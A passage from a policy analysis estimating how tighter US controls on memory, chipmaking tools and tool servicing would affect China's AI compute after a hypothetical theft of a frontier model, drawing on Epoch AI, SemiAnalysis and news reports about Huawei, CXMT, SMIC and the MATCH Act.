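Chan argues that export controls slow China's AI industry in the near term but may speed up its chip industry in the longer run. When Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they order from Huawei, which can spend the money on better designs and more production. Engineers who have rewritten their software for Huawei's Ascend chips have less reason to switch back to Nvidia. Having seen Washington cut off one supply, the Chinese government will spend more to protect itself against losing others.

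Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese companies had 41 per cent by 2025. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) estimates that American companies lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024, although much of that was for phone and computer chips.

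Market share exaggerates the effect, because Huawei's share rises when Nvidia sells less, even if Huawei makes no more chips. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia's shipments to China fell by about 530,000 between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Huawei's rose by less than 272,000, and some of that growth would have happened anyway. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls. That is good evidence that China would have tried to build its own chip industry without the controls, but it doesn't rule out that they made it try harder.

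The dispute depends on whether demand or production capacity limits Huawei's chip sales. If Huawei has unsold chips, each Nvidia chip that Washington blocks could lead to the sale of another Ascend. But if Huawei already sells everything it can make, a new ban would mostly add to demand it cannot meet. In 2026 the limit was clearly production, especially the supply of memory. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's planned 750,000 950PRs would fall short of demand. Beijing was also holding back H200s to protect the market for Chinese chips, so Huawei had little need for a US ban to bring it buyers. Growing stocks of unsold Ascends, or shorter waits for delivery, would be signs that production was no longer the limit.

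Even if Huawei could expand production, the extra chips would arrive late. JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend. If Huawei started making 5 per cent more chips on the day of a new control, it would finish about 15,000 extra H100e within the year. These would replace 6 per cent of a loss of 228,000 H100e, and by the end of that year most stolen models would no longer be worth having.

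A lasting ban could have a larger effect. If Nvidia had resumed licensed sales at their autumn pace, a ban would free up $9.6 billion a year in Chinese spending, four-fifths of Huawei's expected AI chip revenue. Huawei could not fill those orders in 2027, but the prospect of them would help justify new factories. This is a stronger argument against a permanent ban than against one that Washington lifts after a year.

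Software could improve sooner, because it doesn't depend on new factories. If Chinese developers lose their rented Nvidia chips, they will have to do more work on Ascends, and the faults they find will help Huawei improve CANN. China may have about 1.6 million H100e of Ascends by the end of 2026. Getting 10 per cent more work out of them through better software would be equivalent to adding 160,000 H100e, or 70 per cent of the 228,000 lost, although the chips' count in H100e would not change. Only part of any gain would be a response to the new control, because Chinese developers were already short of chips and trying to get more out of their Ascends.

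## Estimating the effect of tighter memory controls

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main reason Huawei cannot make more Ascend chips. Washington has restricted HBM sales to China since December 2024, so tighter controls can remove only the foreign memory that still gets through and some of what Chinese factories make with foreign tools and materials.

### Making a stack

A stack of HBM consists of eight or more chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on top of a base chip that passes data to and from the processor. The factory prints the DRAM on a silicon wafer, etches thousands of narrow holes through each chip and fills them with copper. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, carry data between the layers. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, uses 3,000 vias per layer, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026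 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026).

The factory next glues the wafer to a carrier so that it does not break, grinds it down to about 50 micrometres (roughly half the thickness of a sheet of paper) and cuts it into chips. It tests the chips, stacks and bonds the good ones, and tests the finished stack. A packaging company then mounts several stacks beside a processor.

The test before stacking is essential when yields are low. If only 30 per cent of the DRAM chips worked and the factory stacked them untested, about one stack of eight in 15,000 would have no bad chip in it. But no earlier test can catch a fault that the bonding itself causes, and one bad layer can ruin the good ones around it. The overall yield is therefore roughly

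$$Y = f \times b^{\,n}$$

where *f* is the share of DRAM chips that work, *b* the chance that bonding one layer succeeds and *n* the number of layers. If *b* is 95.6 per cent, 70 per cent of eight-layer stacks survive, but only 59 per cent of twelve-layer ones.

HardverFokusz.hu puts CXMT's yield at 30 per cent before stacking and 70 per cent during stacking, but gives no source for the split. The combined yield would be 21 per cent, so CXMT would have to make about 38 DRAM chips for each working stack of eight. A factory with an overall yield of 70 per cent would have to make about 11.

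### The 2024 rule and its gaps

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to export any memory stack that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, a threshold every HBM stack then in production exceeded. The rule also covers Samsung and SK Hynix, because they use American equipment. By default, BIS refuses licences for sales to Chinese companies.

A licence exception allows exports of some memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* equates that threshold with HBM2, a generation of memory from 2016. The exception does little for Huawei because the finished chip generally has to fall below the limits for AI processors.

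The rule does not cover HBM already mounted beside a processor, as long as processing is the package's main function. The limits on AI chips apply to such packages instead. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), several Taiwanese companies reportedly exploited this exception in late 2024 and early 2025 by loosely attaching Samsung memory to very simple processors, so that buyers could remove it in China.

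*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, alleges that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied such packages and that the processors in them did not work. Because the companies' revenue had returned to normal, the study suggests that the trade had stopped by September 2025. If the processors did not work, processing was hardly the packages' main function, and the existing rule arguably already forbade the sales. Closing this gap would then mostly require inspecting suspicious orders.

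Chinese chipmakers also buy HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. That trade is already illegal, so tightening the controls here also means enforcing them better.

Equipment and materials are the one area where Washington could extend the law itself. Epoch AI lists the steps in stacking chips and finds no export controls on the machines that cut thinned wafers, bond chips together or inspect the bonds. The step that glues wafers to carriers is also uncontrolled, and the American companies 3M and Brewer Science are among its main suppliers. CXMT is not on the Entity List. CSIS cites an unconfirmed report that Japan, whose toolmakers sell to CXMT, argued against listing it.

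### From stacks to chips

The number of AI chips that a supply of memory can support is

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{stacks} \times \text{packaging yield}}{\text{stacks per chip}}$$

Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips if none were lost in packaging, or 200,000 at the 80 per cent packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes. The newer Ascend 950DT uses only four stacks, so the same supply would be enough for 400,000 chips at that yield, but each provides about 0.5 H100e, compared with 0.76 for the 910C.

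Later estimates of CXMT's output in 2026 vary widely. In February 2026, AI Frontiers guessed that Chinese companies would make 7 million "dies", enough for about 600,000 AI chips. The calculation works only if "dies" means complete stacks, because 7 million single layers would make fewer than 900,000 stacks. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese memory could support 240,000 950DTs in 2026. Under its assumptions about packaging and Huawei's share, that implies about 1.4 million stacks from CXMT. The 2025 forecast therefore now looks somewhat high, and the February guess far too high. Patel and colleagues were more accurate in predicting that CXMT would probably reach HBM3E, a more advanced generation, during 2026, though CXMT has made it only in small quantities.

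### How much of the foreign stockpile remains

The published counts put the stockpile at about 13 million stacks but differ on who supplied them. Patel and colleagues attribute 11.4 million to Samsung and the rest to other suppliers and routes. Samsung's share includes 7 million from the month between the rule's announcement and the deadline for sellers to comply. AI Frontiers adds 6 million earlier stacks to the same 7 million and attributes all 13 million to Samsung. The 7 million that Epoch AI counted for December 2024 is therefore already included in the total.

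Thirteen million stacks would make 1.6 million 910Cs with no losses. To estimate what was left at the start of 2026, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of them, or 10.4 million. Huawei then made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but making them used 7.6 million at an 80 per cent packaging yield. That leaves 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same yield.

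Epoch AI also estimates that memory smuggled in 2025 let Huawei save enough of its stockpile that year for another 150,000 chips. The remainder is sensitive to each of these assumptions.

| Assumption | Stacks left at the start of 2026 | 910Cs they could supply |
|---|---|---|
| 70% packaging yield, no help from smuggling | 1.7 million | 150,000 |
| 80% packaging yield, no help from smuggling | 2.8 million | 280,000 |
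| 80% packaging yield, with smuggling in 2025 | 4.3 million | 430,000 |
| As in the second row, but Huawei got all 13 million | 5.4 million | 540,000 |

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest during 2026. Sales suggest that Huawei may be slightly behind that schedule, since IDC's count for the first half of the year is only 38 per cent of the 1.5 million Huawei chips that Epoch AI expects for the full year. If 910Cs made up a steady share of sales and Huawei kept the same pace in the second half, about a million stacks would remain in December, enough for 100,000 chips. Other Chinese companies may still hold some of the 2.6 million stacks that did not go to Huawei.

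A new control cannot affect any of this memory. But Huawei will make fewer 910Cs in 2027 as the memory runs out, even if Washington does nothing. If Washington tightened the memory rules in early 2027 in response to a theft, analysts could easily credit the new rules with a fall in production that would have happened anyway.

### Chinese HBM in late 2026

In October, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Reuters added details from two unnamed people on 28 October. *CXMT to start AI memory production as only 20% to 30% of chips work* (Popa, 2026) reported that CXMT planned to begin production within two months, with a yield of 20 to 30 per cent. SK Hynix's yield is about 70 per cent. One of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3. CXMT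 has sent customers a second version with changes meant to raise the yield.

Making HBM at such a low yield is expensive, both because it wastes wafers and because the same wafers could make ordinary DRAM, which is selling at record prices. CXMT made a net profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. It can easily afford to subsidise HBM, but it gives up a lot of profit on each wafer it moves from DRAM to HBM. The prospectus for its July stock market listing includes no HBM project.

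CXMT is also building a $2.5 billion HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of the year, with a capacity of about 30,000 "units" a month. If a unit is a wafer, that matches the number of HBM wafers SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to be starting each month by then. If a unit is a finished stack, a year's output would supply only 72,000 950DTs. A smaller company, XMC, has been building an HBM line in Wuhan since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed that the line is producing anything.

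Huawei says it designed two kinds of HBM itself but does not say who makes them. Tom's Hardware describes the memory in Huawei's Atlas 350 card, which uses the Ascend 950PR, as 112 gigabytes of HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses something closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones. An apparent photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM. The memory is also less than half as fast as the H100's, which fits that explanation. If Epoch AI is right, most of the "HBM" Huawei shipped in 2026 was a type of memory CXMT can already mass-produce.

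The shortage has also raised prices. In September, Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised the prices of current and upcoming AI chips by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs rose. Epoch AI assumes a 950DT costs $20,000. The same increase would raise that to between $24,000 and $30,000, or about $48,000 to $59,000 per H100e. Smuggled Nvidia chips have sold for $23,000 to $51,500 per H100e, so more expensive Ascends make smuggling more attractive. Export controls are only partly responsible for the increases, because memory has become more expensive everywhere.

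### Epoch AI's study of Huawei

Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia is the most detailed study of how memory limits Chinese chip production. It estimates how many chips each source of memory could support in 2026 and adds them up. The table converts these estimates into H100e and shows which sources tighter controls could restrict.

| Source of memory | Chip | Number in 2026 | H100e | Within reach of a tighter memory control? |
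|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 | No |
| Foreign stockpile | 910C | 430,000 | 327,000 | No |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 121,000 | Only through tools and materials |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | Yes |

These add up to about 870,000 H100e, close to the study's total of 880,000. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100e, so Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power, or 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. The total of 1.5 million Huawei chips matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of what the company expected.

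The estimate for Chinese HBM is probably too high. Epoch AI allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the AI chip that uses it. CXMT began trial production of HBM3E in August, so the first Ascends containing it should not appear before January. The 240,000 chips would therefore have to use CXMT's older HBM3, which CXMT has sent to Huawei only as samples, according to Tom's Hardware. Without those chips, Huawei's output for 2026 falls to about 760,000 H100e.

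For later years, the study estimates what Huawei could make with HBM from CXMT and XMC alone. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM each month: 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 per cent in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. It also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells it all to Huawei, and that Nvidia gets 52 per cent of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44 per cent in each of the next two years.

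On these assumptions, Huawei makes about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. The gap in 2026 is mainly due to memory supply, since Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese factories. By 2028 Nvidia has only 11 times as much, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory has grown from 2.7-fold to ninefold. Measured by memory speed, which matters more than computing power for running a stolen model, Huawei's output is 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028.

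Two timing assumptions together cut Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Epoch AI treats SemiAnalysis's wafer figures as rates reached only at the end of each year, and it adds the five-month delay.

The 1 per cent leaves out chips with slower memory, which Huawei could also make without foreign memory. In 2026 those chips, the 950PRs, contribute three times as much computing power as the chips with Chinese HBM. Together they come to 500,000 H100e, or 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's output, compared with about 0.5 per cent for the chips with Chinese HBM alone.

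### What closing the gaps would remove

Smuggled stacks are the only finished memory that tighter controls could still stop. Epoch AI's estimate of 80,000 chips implies that smugglers brought about 400,000 stacks to Huawei in 2026, and about 500,000 to all Chinese companies combined. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. It treats unusual revenue at CoAsia and Faraday as revenue from smuggling and assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte. At three times that price, which is plausible given what Reuters heard about unofficial channels, the same revenue would have bought a third as many stacks. But smuggling may grow once the stockpile runs out.

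Each million 24-gigabyte stacks can supply 200,000 950DTs, which together match about 100,000 H100s in arithmetic and 240,000 in memory speed. The table applies this ratio to three rates of smuggling. The last column assumes that enforcement halves the trade after six months, as the estimate for smuggled chips does.

| Stacks smuggled in a year under today's rules | Gross loss if all of it stops at once | The same loss in H100s of memory speed | Gross loss if it halves after six months |
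|---|---|---|---|
| 170,000 (price of $45 per gigabyte) | 17,000 H100e | 40,000 | 4,000 H100e |
| 500,000 (price of $15) | 50,000 H100e | 120,000 | 13,000 H100e |
| 1.5 million (smuggling triples) | 150,000 H100e | 360,000 | 38,000 H100e |

Completely ending smuggling at the middle rate would deny China less than 2 per cent of the 2.9 to 3.1 million H100e it may have at home. It would not reduce the memory China gets inside finished Nvidia chips. Nvidia apparently sold 70,000 to 96,000 H200s to Chinese customers in its autumn quarter. At 141 gigabytes each, these contained 10 to 14 million gigabytes of HBM, compared with 12 million in the 500,000 smuggled stacks. A single quarter of licensed sales may therefore have supplied about as much foreign HBM as a year of smuggling.

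Controls on materials might deny as much computing power as better enforcement. A factory uses up adhesive with every wafer, whereas a bonding machine lasts for years, so a ban on materials could have an effect within months if CXMT held little stock and had no Chinese supplier. Based on the wafer figures, Chinese HBM could support about 400,000 H100e in 2027 if yields do not change. If a ban cut CXMT's HBM output by a fifth, which is a guess, and the shortage reached finished Ascends after six months, the loss over the year would be at least 40,000 H100e. A grace period would probably eliminate the loss, since Chinese buyers took delivery of 7 million stacks in one month of 2024.

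These losses are small because the existing control already achieves most of the possible reduction in China's compute. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the processors that Chinese factories could supply, but only about 300,000 without foreign memory. The higher figure is unrealistic because it would require at least 40 million stacks in a market that is already sold out. Still, lifting the control would add far more to China's compute than tightening it would take away. Beijing asked for the control to be relaxed during the 2025 trade talks.

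### Slower memory

Huawei can respond to a loss of HBM by making a 950PR in place of each 950DT that it lacks the memory for. China would then lose no computing power as counted in H100e, so *s*, the share of the loss that China replaces, would be 1. But the 950PR's memory is only 40 per cent as fast as the 950DT's, so *s* would be 0.4 if measured by memory speed. In the middle row of the table, China would still lose the memory speed of 72,000 H100s.

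Text generation would be slower, but prompts would take no longer to read. Patel and colleagues consider such memory unsuitable for leading language models at scale. This seems too sweeping, given how many 950PRs Huawei plans to ship, although those chips are meant to work alongside others with faster memory. The substitution also requires ordinary memory, which has itself become scarce and expensive.

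### A faster ramp at CXMT

CXMT's yield will affect China's compute much more than smuggled memory will. If Chinese HBM supports 400,000 H100e in 2027 at a yield of 25 per cent, each additional percentage point adds 16,000. Raising the yield to just over 28 per cent would offset the loss of 500,000 smuggled stacks, and raising it to SK Hynix's 70 per cent would add 720,000 H100e.

A better yield would not necessarily cancel the effect of a new control. CXMT is already trying to raise its yield as fast as it can, so most of any improvement would happen without the control and belongs in the baseline. As long as Huawei has more processors than memory, each smuggled stack that Washington stops still deprives China of about a fifth of a 950DT. The loss disappears only when memory is no longer scarce, because Huawei could then replace a missing foreign stack with a Chinese one. Epoch AI expects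 memory to remain the limit until about 2028.

Epoch AI also considers a rapid expansion, in which Chinese factories start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30 per cent of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. Huawei's output would be at least four times all the compute now in China, but it would arrive years after a model stolen in 2026 had lost its value.

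## Estimating the effect of bans on chipmaking tools and their servicing

An AI chip needs a processor as well as memory. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chipmaker, depends on imported machines to make the processors for Huawei's Ascend chips. The United States could try to stop China from buying more of these machines. It could also try to stop foreign engineers from maintaining the ones China already has, which is the only way export controls could reduce the output of those machines.

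### Printing advanced chips on older machines

A chip factory, or fab, builds each chip in layers. For each layer, a machine called a scanner shines light through a patterned plate onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive film, and other machines etch the pattern into the material below. Half the distance between neighbouring lines can be no smaller than about

$$d = k\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and *k* is a factor that cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

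SMIC's best scanners use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. These immersion scanners keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises *NA* to 1.35. At best, *d* is 36 nanometres, which puts the lines 72 nanometres apart. The tightest wiring on a "7-nanometre" chip (the name is not a measurement) needs lines about 40 nanometres apart. ASML's newest machines can print such lines in one exposure with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, but the Dutch government has never let the company sell one to China.

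SMIC gets around the limit with multi-patterning, which its 7-nanometre-class processes depend on, according to Wccftech's *China’s Chip Industry Depends on One Key Piece of Equipment from ASML*. In the simplest version, the fab prints every other line, etches the wafer, coats it again and prints the missing lines in the gaps. In another, it deposits a thin film on both sides of each printed line and then removes the line, leaving two lines of film where there was one.

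Every extra step takes machine time and can ruin chips. If the second set of lines lands a few nanometres out of place, wires that should be separate may touch. Hindustan Times reported in December 2026 that industry insiders put the yield from this approach at about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80 per cent. If every step had the same independent chance of ruining a chip, lowering the yield that far would take about four times as many steps. Yield also depends on the size of the chip, and the newspaper does not say which chips the insiders meant.

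At a yield of 40 per cent, SMIC has to process two wafers to get as many working chips as another fab would get from one. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the newspaper that Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips any further with the tools they have.

Multi-patterning also makes the machines around the scanner more important, because it adds so much depositing, etching and measuring.

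| Tool | What it does | Main foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanner | Prints the pattern | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon (Japan) |
| Scanner light source | Supplies the laser light | Cymer (owned by ASML), Gigaphoton (Japan) |
| Etching machine | Cuts the pattern into the wafer | Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Deposition machine | Adds thin films | Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron |
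| Inspection machine | Finds defects and misaligned layers | KLA (US) |

China's own etching and deposition machines are good enough, or nearly so, for making advanced chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, though they may be slower and fewer in number. Scanners are much harder to replace. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* says China has no domestic equivalent for volume manufacturing, and that nobody has confirmed that the scanner made by the Chinese company SMEE is used in production.

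### Gaps between the American and allied rules

The United States restricts many tools according to the fab that will use them. Its October 2023 rule kept ASML's mid-range immersion scanners out of only a "limited number" of advanced Chinese fabs, according to an ASML statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China*. The Netherlands has barred sales of EUV machines to China since 2019 and extended its curbs to the best immersion scanners in 2023. In September 2024 it took over the licensing of two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from the United States. Japan tightened its rules in 2023 and 2024, but neither Japan nor the Netherlands has gone as far as Congress now proposes.

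Many Chinese companies can therefore still buy immersion scanners. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, says ASML sold most of its immersion systems to China in 2024. It criticizes the rules for barring sales to particular companies rather than to the whole country. A fab-by-fab ban is hard to enforce because the buyer can move a scanner after delivery. Even if the new scanner stays where it is, it may free an older one for advanced work elsewhere.

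The rules on servicing differ more. Americans need a licence to service controlled scanners at a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, but Domino Theory's *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy With Chip Gear Export Controls* notes that the US rule on foreign-made goods does not explicitly cover services after the sale. ASML and Tokyo Electron can therefore keep servicing machines in advanced fabs where Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not. ChinaTalk says servicing can bring in up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income, so the American companies have a commercial reason to want equal rules.

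### How many scanners China has bought

Chinese buyers accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024. Some of this buying was stockpiling. An economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* said Beijing was stocking up "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". China's share of ASML's total revenue has since fallen to 19 per cent in the first nine months of 2026.

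Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China has at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. That implies it bought at least 170 in three years. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that China spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, or about $76 million each if it bought 170. That is a believable price for an immersion scanner, so the two figures are roughly consistent. The count may include some simpler "dry" scanners, which print coarser layers.

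### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill introduced in both chambers of Congress on 2 April 2026, would close most of these gaps. The original version would have banned immersion scanners and cryogenic etching machines from all of China, but the sponsors dropped the etching machines from that ban two weeks later. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against the bill by amuse on X, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 36 votes to 8.

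The table compares the Senate's version with the one that Representative Michael Baumgartner offered in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The dates assume that the bill becomes law on 31 December.

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Tools barred from the whole country | Listed types, plus others that China cannot make in volume to a comparable standard | All DUV immersion scanners |
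| Fabs under the strictest controls | Advanced fabs; SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC; every Chinese toolmaker | Fabs linked to SMIC, Huawei and the main memory makers |
| Servicing at those fabs | Licence required | Licence required, with a policy of refusal |
| Time for allies to adopt matching rules | 240 days, to 28 August 2027 | 150 days, to 30 May 2027 |
| Longest extension | 60 days, to 27 October | 90 days, to 28 August |

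The two deadlines explain why some news reports give allies five months and others eight.

#### How the House version would work

Officials would have 90 days to list the tools and fabs that matter most. They would immediately start negotiating with the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries, and report to Congress within 120 days. If a country had not adopted equivalent rules by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose American rules on that country's exports.

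Commerce would claim authority over a foreign machine because of the American technology in it, however small the share. It could also restrict the machine's American components. Those named for review include lasers, optics, light sources and the chucks that hold a wafer in place. BIS would write to the heads of foreign toolmakers to explain the rules and the penalties. If an ally later adopted equivalent controls, Washington could lift its own, but it would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules.

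The text exempts existing plants in China that foreign companies own and run. Its definition of servicing covers remote diagnosis, software updates and training, so an ASML engineer could not avoid the ban by giving instructions over the phone.

The House version is less clear about which servicing licences Commerce would grant. Its operative clauses require a licence but do not tell officials to refuse one. A later clause requires officials to certify each year that they or an ally review servicing applications under the "same standard" as tool sales, a presumption of denial. Commerce could probably justify either a lenient or a strict policy. The Senate version is clearer. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it calls for denial. But the Senate version requires Commerce to act only if diplomacy has failed and further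 delay would materially harm national security.

The House version would expire after five years. ChinaTalk, writing about earlier versions, says the bill would prevent any future president from reversing the controls on their own, but that would be true only until the law expired.

#### Where the bill stood on 3 December 2026

Congress had not passed the MATCH Act by 3 December, and its supporters hoped to attach it to the defence bill. The House approved its version of that bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The two chambers were now in final negotiations over the bill, and party leaders were considering merging it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

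Support for the MATCH Act had grown over the previous month. On 12 November the Republican chairs of three House committees called for passing it and three other technology bills as part of the defence bill. A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, added to the pressure. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

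In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), one advocate of the bills put the chance that at least a couple would pass at up to 65 per cent. The MATCH Act alone presumably has a lower chance, because it faces the strongest foreign opposition. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on 25 November that his government was focused on stopping it. A ministry spokesperson had called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026).

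UA.News' *EU criticizes US bill on control of European chip exports* reports that Germany has objected too, and that French President Emmanuel Macron called the approach coercion. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. European politicians also complain of a double standard, since the US government has licensed sales of Nvidia's chips to China while trying to stop sales of Dutch machines.

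Like the Chip Security Act, the bill belongs in the baseline if it becomes law before a theft. If it fails, the president could still do much of what it requires. For example, the House text refers to exemptions for allied countries in the current regulations, and Commerce could remove those exemptions. TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) cites a Dutch report from August that Washington was preparing to press for a near-total ban. A theft would give American officials a stronger case to make to the Dutch government, especially if they could share the evidence.

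### From scanners to AI chips

The dispute over the bill is mostly about machines and revenue. To find out what a ban on new scanners would do to China's compute, one first needs to know how many AI chips a scanner can produce. If a fab used one scanner only for AI processors, its annual output in H100e would be

$$H = \frac{365\,x}{p} \times n \times Y \times h$$

where *x* is the number of exposures the scanner makes in a day, *p* the number of immersion exposures each wafer needs, *n* the number of processor dies on a wafer, *Y* the yield and *h* the computing power of one die.

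ASML's NXT:1980i can expose more than 6,000 wafers a day, according to Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines*. This figure counts exposures, not finished wafers, because multi-patterning exposes the same wafer many times. The middle column assumes half the advertised speed and 50 immersion exposures per wafer. The right column makes every uncertain assumption less favorable to China. Both columns assume 80 dies per wafer and 0.38 H100e per die, since Huawei's two-die 910C counts as 0.76 H100e.

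| | Central case | Pessimistic case for China |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures per day | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 50 | 80 |
| Yield | 40% | 20% |
| Finished wafers per scanner per year | 21,900 | 9,125 |
| Output per scanner, H100e per year | 266,000 | 55,000 |
| Scanners needed for 880,000 H100e | 4 | 16 |

The 880,000 H100e in the last row is Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026. Even in the pessimistic case, 16 scanners, less than 5 per cent of those in China, could print all of Huawei's processors. A real fab would need more, because it dedicates scanners to particular layers and keeps some spare. The exposures per wafer and dies per wafer are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong for scanners to be what limits AI chip production today.

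Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese factories could supply processors for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. Those chips would provide 3.8 million H100e, over four times Huawei's estimated output, which also suggests that a shortage of memory limits Huawei's production. As long as it does, extra scanners at SMIC would mostly make processors that Huawei lacked the memory to finish, or chips for phones.

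A ban on new scanners would therefore remove almost no AI compute in the first year. A scanner delivered after the theft would also need installation and testing, and its first chips would take months more to finish.

The ban would do much more damage to the rest of China's chip industry. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines. A government that wanted to punish China might welcome this, but it would also harm buyers elsewhere. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC also rely heavily on ASML's equipment, and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that disrupting their production would raise the prices of servers and other devices. American AI companies buy those servers too.

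### Cutting off servicing

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and do preventive maintenance. The laser in a DUV scanner gradually uses up its gases, so engineers have to renew the light source regularly. Multi-patterning makes calibration more important because each new exposure has to line up with the earlier ones.

Without this work, output would probably fall in two ways. Accuracy would drift, so the machines would keep running but more of the chips would fail. As parts wore out, some machines would then stop altogether. The share of a fab's output that survives is

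$$q = a \times \frac{Y_{\text{after}}}{Y_{\text{before}}}$$

where *a* is the share of machines still running. If 60 per cent of SMIC's machines still worked after a year and the yield had fallen from 40 to 30 per cent, *q* would be 45 per cent.

The effect on AI chips depends on who bears the shortage. The next table starts from a possible processor output of 3.8 million H100e a year and an actual output of 880,000, and assumes that memory supply does not change.

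| Share of advanced output that survives | Possible processors, H100e per year | AI chips lost if they have priority | AI chips lost if all customers share the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4 million | None | 88,000 |
| 45% | 1.7 million | None | 484,000 |
| 10% | 380,000 | 500,000 | 792,000 |

These annual rates apply once output has fallen, so the loss in the first year would be smaller. Wafers already past the printing stage would also keep turning into finished chips for several months.

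A state that had just stolen a frontier model would presumably put AI chips ahead of phones. SMIC's advanced output could then fall by more than three-quarters before Huawei ran short of processors. If Patel and colleagues overestimated the supply of processors by a factor of two, a fall of just over half would be enough to cause a shortage.

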